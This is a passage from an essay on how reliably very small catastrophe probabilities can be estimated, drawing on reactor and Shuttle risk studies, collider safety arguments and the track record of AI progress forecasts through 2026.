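Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if the electricity grid fails, which happens once in ten years, and two backup generators both fail to start. If each generator has a one in 100 chance of failing, the annual risk is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. If a flood also knocks out the grid and both generators once in 1,000 years, the annual risk rises to about one in 1,000, a hundred times higher, although the generators are as reliable as before. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011,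 when an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami that followed flooded backup generators.

People can also easily underestimate how small risks add up. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used reactors as an example in a 1974 passage that Farnam Street's *Mental Model* quotes. If a system has 1,000 essential parts and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%.

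The first large test of the method on nuclear power was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US government. It put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about one in 20,000 per year of operation. It also estimated that 100 reactors together had about a one in a million chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

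A 1978 expert review praised the study's method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had rated small leaks and human error as more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most.

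American power reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one such meltdown, four times the rate the study predicted. One event is weak evidence, since the study's own figure implies a 22% chance of at least one meltdown in that time. So the estimate for meltdowns was probably too low, but within about a factor of ten. The study's estimate of one in a million for mass deaths is still untested, because even if the true risk were one in 1,000 a year, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such accident in 50 years.

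### The Space Shuttle

The figure NASA's managers gave for the risk of a Shuttle launch shows how far off a tiny probability can be without such analysis. Price recounts that after the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 per launch. At those odds, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in 270 years of daily launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

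The shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, a rate of about one in 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two shuttles was 39% if the engineers' estimate was right and about one in a million if the managers' was.

The Shuttle's flight record before *Challenger* could not have settled the argument. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the risk of loss was one in 100 per flight. The managers treated their target as an estimate, while the engineers also had evidence about the parts. Some engineers had warned for months about the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and on the night before the launch they argued for hours that the weather was too cold.

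### One in a million for an AI catastrophe by 2030

The XPT's organisers grouped participants by how much AI worried them. In 2022 the median member of the sceptical group gave a one in a million chance that by 2030 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity. The group's median for human extinction by then was so low that the published results show it as 0%.

The sceptics have no equally likely outcomes to count, similar cases or tested theory, so they have to justify a very small probability by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The forecasters' written arguments, which Hadshar summarises, can supply some of these steps. Sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time, it might have no reason to harm people, people might not give it control of critical systems, and they would defend themselves. Some forecasters added that millions of people live in very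 remote places, which is a good reason to doubt extinction but matters much less for an event that kills one person in ten.

Six steps with a one in ten chance each would give one in a million. Each figure sounds reasonable alone, but the later ones have to assume that the earlier steps have happened. In a world where AI is advanced, hostile and in control of critical systems, a one in ten chance that human defences fail looks far too low. If the last three steps have even odds instead, the total is one in 8,000. The chain also leaves out people who use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, which doesn't require the AI to be hostile. If that route alone had a chance of one in 100,000, the sceptics' figure would be at least ten times too low.

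The best support for the figure is the short deadline, since AI in 2022 was a long way from being able to kill hundreds of millions of people and 2030 was only eight years off. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave a natural catastrophe of the same size a 0.0026% chance by 2030, 26 times what the sceptics gave an AI one. The deadline might also explain this gap, because a volcano can erupt in any year, while AI that dangerous would first have to be developed. The deadline is weaker support now that AI has advanced so quickly. In 2026 the median LEAP expert gave a similar catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance even if progress was slow, which is 800 times the sceptics' figure.

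A defender could add that the superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers were also less worried than average, giving a median probability of one in 100,000 for a catastrophe by 2030. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may just know what their friends think.

Even if the sceptics were right, their number might not be low enough to dismiss the danger. Price suggests one in 10 million, the accident rate per flight, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The sceptics' figure is ten times that limit, although it covers an eight-year period rather than a single flight.

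Lowering an estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would require three more obstacles, each of which would stop nine out of ten catastrophes even after all the others had failed. A fault-tree analyst would want test data for each. The forecasters' arguments include plausible obstacles, but nobody has measured how often any of them would work.

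## The case that a possible mistake in the argument sets a lower limit

Suppose engineers tested every obstacle between AI and a catastrophe, multiplied the probabilities, and got one in a billion. They could still have misplaced a decimal point or overlooked a route to disaster. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued that when a calculated probability is this small, the chance of such a mistake usually matters more than the calculation.

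A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Readers need the probability without that assumption. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability has two parts:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "if", so P(*X*|*A*) is the published figure and P(*X*|not *A*) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

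In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and gives that another one in 1,000:

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001001

That is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the reader would end up with practically the same number even if the published figure were zero. The same doubts would hardly change an ordinary forecast, turning a published 10% into 9.99%.

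### Falling back on earlier beliefs

A mistake could mean that the true risk is higher or lower than the published one, but these two possibilities don't cancel out, as Alexander (2010) explains in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, but there is a 1% chance that a bug has made the model worthless. If the election looks like a coin toss without the model, the incumbent's chance of losing is at least 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200, which is five million times the model's figure.

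Someone who finds the bug goes back to what they believed before they saw the model, and has no reason to think the incumbent is even safer than the model implied. If they know that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time, as Alexander mentions in a footnote, the possible bug adds only one in 1,000 to the chance of losing.

An argument with a 1% chance of being flawed can therefore lower a probability by a factor of 100 at most, however tiny the number it produces. Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who calculated that the odds against a living cell forming by chance were 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic was probably right, but the calculation assumed that all the parts came together at random at once, which isn't how biologists think life began. The creationist didn't allow for the chance that this assumption was wrong.

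### Theory, model and calculation

As komponisto argued, people who doubt a calculation need reasons for their doubt, and error rates are one such reason. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical research, which found that journals had retracted about one paper in 16,000. The researchers estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Journals also leave many flawed papers unretracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than these retraction rates.

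Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw in an argument by dividing the argument into theory, model and calculation. For example, astronomers who want to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth need a theory of gravity. They also need a model that includes the asteroid's position, its speed and the planets that might deflect it, and then they have to do the calculation.

P(*A*) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation is correct)

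With invented probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the argument has a 98.4% chance of being sound and a 1.6% chance of being flawed. A theory only has to be adequate for the job. For example, Newton's theory of gravity is false, but it works well enough for most asteroids.

Each part has failed in practice:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.
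- **Model:** The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction in one of the ingredients. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Errors in theory are the hardest to estimate, because nobody can list the discoveries that physicists haven't made yet. In Practical Ethics' *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord pointed out that physicists in the 1880s would have given lasers no chance of existing.

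Calculation errors are easier to count. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful and suggest an error rate of one in 1,000 per simple calculation. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results.

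These error rates are easy to misuse. Most of the mistakes in the journals were rounding and copying errors, few of which would turn a safe result into a dangerous one. If "flawed" covers mistakes of any size, flaws are common but the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is tiny. Counting only mistakes that overturn the conclusion makes flaws rarer and raises that chance. Someone who multiplies the high error rate from the broad definition by the higher chance of catastrophe from the narrow one will exaggerate the risk.

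### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, when physicists were preparing to start one near New York, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", clumps of exotic matter that could turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. From this they calculated that the risk was below two in a billion for each year of operation.

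Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, since frequent disasters would leave most surviving observers on planets that formed early. Their new upper limit was one in a trillion a year, 2,000 times lower than the old one. So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger was greater than people thought.

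Physicists also changed their arguments about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine near Geneva. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that in 1999 physicists ruled out black holes in any collider for the foreseeable future. Two years later, other physicists showed that the LHC might make them. CERN replied in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process no experiment had confirmed. After a leading physicist questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned another study.

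The cosmic-ray argument also needed repair. Black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while some made in a collider would move slowly enough to stay inside it. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with a series of arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate. If those theories are wrong, the black holes should still keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays, and if they were dangerous, it would already have been destroyed. If black holes are both stable and uncharged, either they grow too slowly to matter or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

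CERN's *Safety of the LHC* concludes that the collisions "present no danger", and a committee of outside scientists endorsed that conclusion. Ord and colleagues admired the analysis but didn't think it settled the question. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If there was a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a number that low.

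The history partly supports both sides. Physicists had to correct or replace their safety arguments several times in a decade, which makes one in 10,000 look too low for the chance that such an argument is flawed. But each time they still concluded that the collider was safe. This suggests that disaster was unlikely even when an argument failed, although a handful of corrections can't show that the chance was below 0.15%. Johnson adds a reason to discount these corrections: all five members of the 2008 safety group came from CERN's own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion", but he meant that the cosmic-ray argument settles the matter every time.

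### How independent arguments lower the limit

Every step added to an argument is another place for a mistake. A separate argument for the same conclusion makes that conclusion more reliable, because the second argument may still hold if the first one fails.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if every safety argument fails. With a single argument that has a 1% chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe can't be lower than one in 100,000. If there are three such arguments, each enough on its own and independent of the others, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million, and the limit drops to one in a billion.

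It is difficult to ensure that the three arguments are independent. Even a one in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake that would invalidate all three raises the limit back to about one in a million. A fourth or fifth argument with the same weakness would barely lower it.

An accident at the LHC shows how a mistake can get past several checks. A magnet burst during a test in 2007, and Johnson quotes the director of the American laboratory that built it, who was "dumbfounded" that the designers and four engineering reviews had missed a simple balance of forces. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* cited research in which checking catches about 80% of errors. At that rate, four independent reviews would miss one error in 625. In a machine with thousands of parts, such an error might get through by chance, but reviewers with similar training who look at the same drawings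 are also likely to miss the same things.

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to prove the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally. They also suggest checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. That check would be useful for AI, since a risk model that estimates the chance of an extreme disaster should also predict how often minor ones happen.

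### A million equally confident statements

In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a test of the forecaster rather than the argument. Under this test, anyone who claims to be 99.99% sure of something should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky thought people might manage this for statements as simple as "2 + 2 = 4", but not for ones like "53 is a prime number". The statements can't all be about primes, because each has to rest on separate reasoning.

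Requiring a list of a million equally certain statements seems too strict. Anyone can confirm that 53 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and exhaustion, as komponisto points out, would explain any slips later in a long list. A commenter under *Advancing Certainty* suggested that there may not be a million different subjects on which people can be that sure. If so, failing to produce the list would tell us nothing about the original statement.

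The test is more useful for technology forecasts, where nobody has a short calculation to check. In 2015 some of Alexander's readers gave human-level AI a chance of one in a million or less this century. Alexander replied that a million predictions, at 25 to a page, would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. The readers were claiming that they could fill those books with forecasts about the next hundred years of technology and make only one mistake.

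They were also ruling out routes they had probably never considered. If there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce scientists far cleverer than any alive today, and a 1% chance that those scientists then build human-level AI, that route alone has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding.

The median LEAP expert now puts the chance of AGI before 2100, under that survey's definition, at 80%. Raising a probability from one in a million to 80% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by four million. The last eleven years have produced a lot of evidence, but it is more plausible that one in a million was a bad estimate in 2015.

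### The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues admit that P(*X*|not *A*) is the hardest part of their formula to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table starts from a published risk of one in a billion.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk, if 1 in 100 such arguments is flawed | Overall risk, if 1 in 10,000 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
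| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 910 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the bottom row, doubts about the argument make no difference, because the reader would have put the probability of the catastrophe at one in a billion anyway. In the top row, they raise the estimated risk by a factor of at least ten thousand. The well-known figure of one in a million is therefore an illustration that depends on two guesses, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a general minimum for catastrophic risks.

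Critics worried that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. That reply works less well for colliders, because physicists had described specific ways a collider might be dangerous.

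The formula also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself, which might be mistaken. Ord and colleagues suppose that there is a 90% chance that readers should take published risks at face value and a 10% chance that they should raise one in a billion to one in a million:

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = about one in 10 million

Even a reader who thinks the argument is probably wrong should therefore raise the published figure about a hundredfold. This is a good answer to people who doubt the method, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the method and thinks the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is far below one in 1,000.

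### Why not everything can have the same minimum

Some people turn this reasoning into a rule that no serious possibility should get a probability below one in a million. Such a rule can make the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1, as it would in a lottery with more than a million tickets. Karnofsky makes this objection in the GiveWell essay on model uncertainty. An earlier version appears in the comments on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*. One commenter had put the risk from the LHC at about one in 1,000 because a minority of scientists sometimes turns out to be right. Another replied that 1,001 incompatible minority views can't each have a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The first commenter agreed and said the rule was only a rough guide, to be dropped when it led to contradictions, so readers still have to guess when to trust it.

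Ord and colleagues' formula gives a better answer than the shortcut. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to expect one of the leading AI laboratories to be the first to build AGI, and those reasons have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. All the other companies have to share that one in 1,000. If there are ten million of them, they average one in 10 billion each, and a company that does no AI research, such as a bakery, should get far less. The formula never makes the probabilities add up to more than 1, as the shortcut does by giving every possibility the same minimum.

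The shortcut also causes problems in decisions about charity. In GiveWell's example, someone hears that a donation might save 10⁵⁰ future lives, feels too unsure to put the probability below one in a million, and concludes that the donation is worth 10⁴⁴ lives. Being unsure about the probability has made this person nearly certain about where to give. Karnofsky would instead compare several ways of judging the donation, including how such offers usually turn out, and give less weight to the more uncertain ones. In the simplest version, an estimate with ten times the margin of error gets a hundredth of the weight, so a wild guess about 10⁵⁰ lives changes the decision very little.

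An AI catastrophe is a much broader event than the success of one particular bakery, because it could happen in many ways. The lower limit depends on the probability the forecaster would give it without any special argument for safety. Suppose that figure is 0.08%, the median LEAP expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow. An argument can lower it to one in a million only if the chance that the argument is flawed is below one in 800, which is about as reliable as published papers are by the more favorable estimates. To reach one in a billion, that chance must be below one in 800,000, and nobody has shown that any argument about future technology is that reliable.

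Several independent arguments could together justify a very small probability. But the XPT forecasters' arguments about AI's capabilities, its control of critical systems and human defences are not fully independent, because they all become weaker if AI improves faster than expected. A sceptic can reject the 0.08% and start from one in a million. An argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed could then bring the risk down to about one in a billion, but the sceptic would need evidence for the one in a million.

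## How past AI forecasts turned out

Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at one in a million needs some reason to believe that people can forecast AI that precisely. The obvious evidence is the record of earlier forecasts. In 1958 the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four ten-year predictions that turned out badly. They predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that critics would find real beauty in music composed by a computer, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

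IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a program's imitation of Bach for music by Bach. If we count the music, which is generous, three of the predictions came true nearly 30 years late, and the one about psychology never did.

Over the past ten years, forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, but people still tell this story as a warning against optimism about AI.

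### The 2016 survey after ten years

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, so the ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-seller, but each person saw only four, and some milestones got as few as 24 answers. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to.

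AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median probabilities. Three of the milestones are easy to judge.

| Task | Chance given for mid-2026 | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |

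For the Putnam, the calculation is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student got 90. The squared errors for the three forecasts average 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

But all three events happened, and a test that includes only such events favors forecasters who give everything a high probability. The full list of 32 milestones is a fairer test, and its median probabilities add up to about 13, which is roughly how many milestones the researchers should have expected by now. Levermore (2023) counted ten successes by March 2023. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists eleven in one table and nine in another. The table of nine omits transcribing speech and rebuilding a scene from video. Adding those two to the nine, along with the Putnam and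 everyday translation, gives 13, and a lenient judge would add several more. So the researchers' overall expectation was about right, or somewhat low.

The forecasters were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would master. They gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, and a 5% chance of routinely proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI has since solved hundreds of long-standing open problems, most of them after September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). A strict judge could still say that AI hasn't met the theorem milestone, because it also required the AI to think up the theorems.

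AI had not yet mastered *Angry Birds* when Alexander checked in 2023. The researchers who named a date had therefore missed, since their median answer was a 90% chance by 2022. The forecast for 2026 is harder to score because it depends on what a rich laboratory *could* do in a year, and a laboratory might be able to build a winning AI even if none has. The forecast scores 0.01 if the judge decides that a laboratory could do it and 0.81 otherwise. This one decision changes the average score across 32 milestones by 0.025.

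That is a lot in this setting. Levermore gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21 as of 2023, and they would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 50% further into the future. The *Angry Birds* decision changes the score by half that difference. In the version for Rethink Priorities, a research group, the score was originally 0.19 and rose to 0.21 after a change of mind about two milestones.

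The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked how likely AI was to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by 2026 said 55%, but those asked for the year by which they would be 90% sure also said 2026. The 25% forecast for history essays in the table scores badly, but researchers asked for an even-odds year chose 2023, which is when Alexander thinks AI managed it, so quoting only that date can make the survey look remarkably accurate.

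### The same questions in 2022

The team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts did badly. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived before the median forecast date and none after it. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027.

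Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and decided they must have misunderstood the question. That can't explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which they put between four and ten years away. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met them.

Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds right for the task's difficulty instead of working out a date. They might say three years for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. A medium task would then seem about seven years off whenever anyone asked. The 2016 answers would look good because AI happened to achieve many medium tasks around 2022, and the 2022 answers would look terrible for the same reason.

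The dates fit this fairly well. In the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. A forecaster with a fixed date in mind wouldn't have moved it without new information, and the news about AI in those years was mostly good, which was a reason to move the date earlier.

Forecasts of human-level AI have barely been tested yet. In 2016, the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025. Coefficient Giving reports that the most-cited AI scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median 10% chance that a less demanding form of human-level AI would exist by 2024. Neither happened, as one would expect of events given a 10% chance.

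### The XPT's first 38 results

The XPT's organisers wrote more careful questions and rewarded accuracy, but their forecasters also underestimated AI progress. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
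|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, both groups forecast poorly, but the experts' Brier score of 0.84 was better than the superforecasters' 0.95. The same people expected too much of green technology, so general timidity about technology doesn't explain the misses. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year were also too high, by a factor of 32 for superforecasters and 60 for experts.

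Those errors offset the experts' lead on AI. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile.

Forecasters look less impressive when compared with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but the median only did about as well as extending the trend. These results give some support to both pooling forecasts and extrapolating trends.

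The choice of questions favors the simple rules somewhat. Many of the 38 concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and predicting more of the same works well for both. But a similar pattern appears in a much smaller record. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, reported a Brier score of 0.22 on a year of AI predictions, slightly better than chance. The forecasts did best when there was a trend to extend, and worse when they relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that some area was "hot".

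Short-run accuracy in the XPT had no clear link to views on long-run risk, so the superforecasters' underestimates of AI exam performance do not show that they also underrated the risk of extinction. More questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom and AGI, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. That question is closer to the subject of the long-run dispute than MMLU scores are.

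### AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous math problems. In 2025 the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040, as quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert gave 60% for 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most optimistic quarter gave at least 81% and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or lower.

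On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that the AI model Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Two organisations that maintain Lean, a proof-checking language, certified the proof the day after its release. Claude gave at least substantial assistance, so the proof meets the terms of the panel's question. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had already resolved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September.

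Clay has stricter rules for awarding the prize money. It requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A judge who waited for the prize would have to leave the question open until at least late 2028. The forecast for 2027 would then resolve as "no", but the one for 2040 would almost certainly still resolve as "yes".

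The median forecast of 60% has a respectable-looking Brier score of 0.16, but it would have the same score if the proof had taken until 2039 instead of little more than a year. Forecasts that used an earlier deadline or named a specific date did much worse. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, for a score of 0.86. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd also cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

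Mathematicians were also unprepared for AI's progress. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step toward the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even this in his lifetime.

The same event can resolve one forecasting question but not a stricter one. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge steered the Riemann project, so its proof doesn't qualify. Another Metaculus question, by isinlor (2020), asks whether AI will solve the next Millennium problem, and forecasters put the probability at 38% in November 2025. Whoever resolves that question will have to decide how much human help it allows.

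### A story written in 2021

Forecasters can also write a story about the future instead of a list of probabilities. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes each year in turn. Collier (2026) reviewed the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

In Kokotajlo's story, AI companies earn back their training costs in 2023, the US and China fight over chips, and developers focus less on making models bigger and more on having them work longer before answering, often in teams of models. AI assistants finally catch on in 2026. All of this happened, though the chip controls came in 2022, not in 2024 as in the story. Kokotajlo also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by now, but the actual number is higher.

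Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were just as specific. He thought new chip factories would open quickly and end the shortage in 2024, but they opened late and the shortage got worse. He also predicted that AI propaganda would split Americans into separate internets, one for each political tribe, which didn't happen. Agents did arrive in 2025, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research, not on games such as *Diplomacy* as he had expected. His forecasts about software were more accurate than those about factories and politics.

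Some of the story's predictions are impossible to grade. Kokotajlo says the claims about chip factories included too few numbers to show how wrong they were. He counts the propaganda prediction as a probable failure, but thinks the true effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he had feared, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. By contrast, anyone could check his trivial prediction that an AI would write most of a post on the forum LessWrong that earned over 100 points, and neither of them could remember it happening.

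Kokotajlo also admits to some luck with the exact years. Any single success of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a hundred people write such scenarios and two turn out well by chance, readers hear about those two. A second good scenario from the same writer is harder to attribute to luck. *AI 2027* has done fairly well so far. According to Todd, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

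### Forecasts one or two years ahead

People who follow AI closely have predicted AI systems' test scores well over short periods. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts by 421 people for the end of 2025. The table shows the median answer to several questions.

| Measure | When asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after a new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, or 71.7% after a new model | 88% | 80.9% |
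| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most respondents had found the survey through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Even this enthusiastic group underestimated AI companies' revenue by half. Part of the error came from an old starting figure, since the companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion, which is still too low. The respondents also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk to "high", which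 it did. They overestimated public worry about AI, expecting about three times as much as there was.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. When people agree on next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores would mean, the scores can't settle their disagreement.

Todd's October 2026 scoring covers a period of faster progress. Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. AI reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders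 were only slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months generally took six to eighteen.

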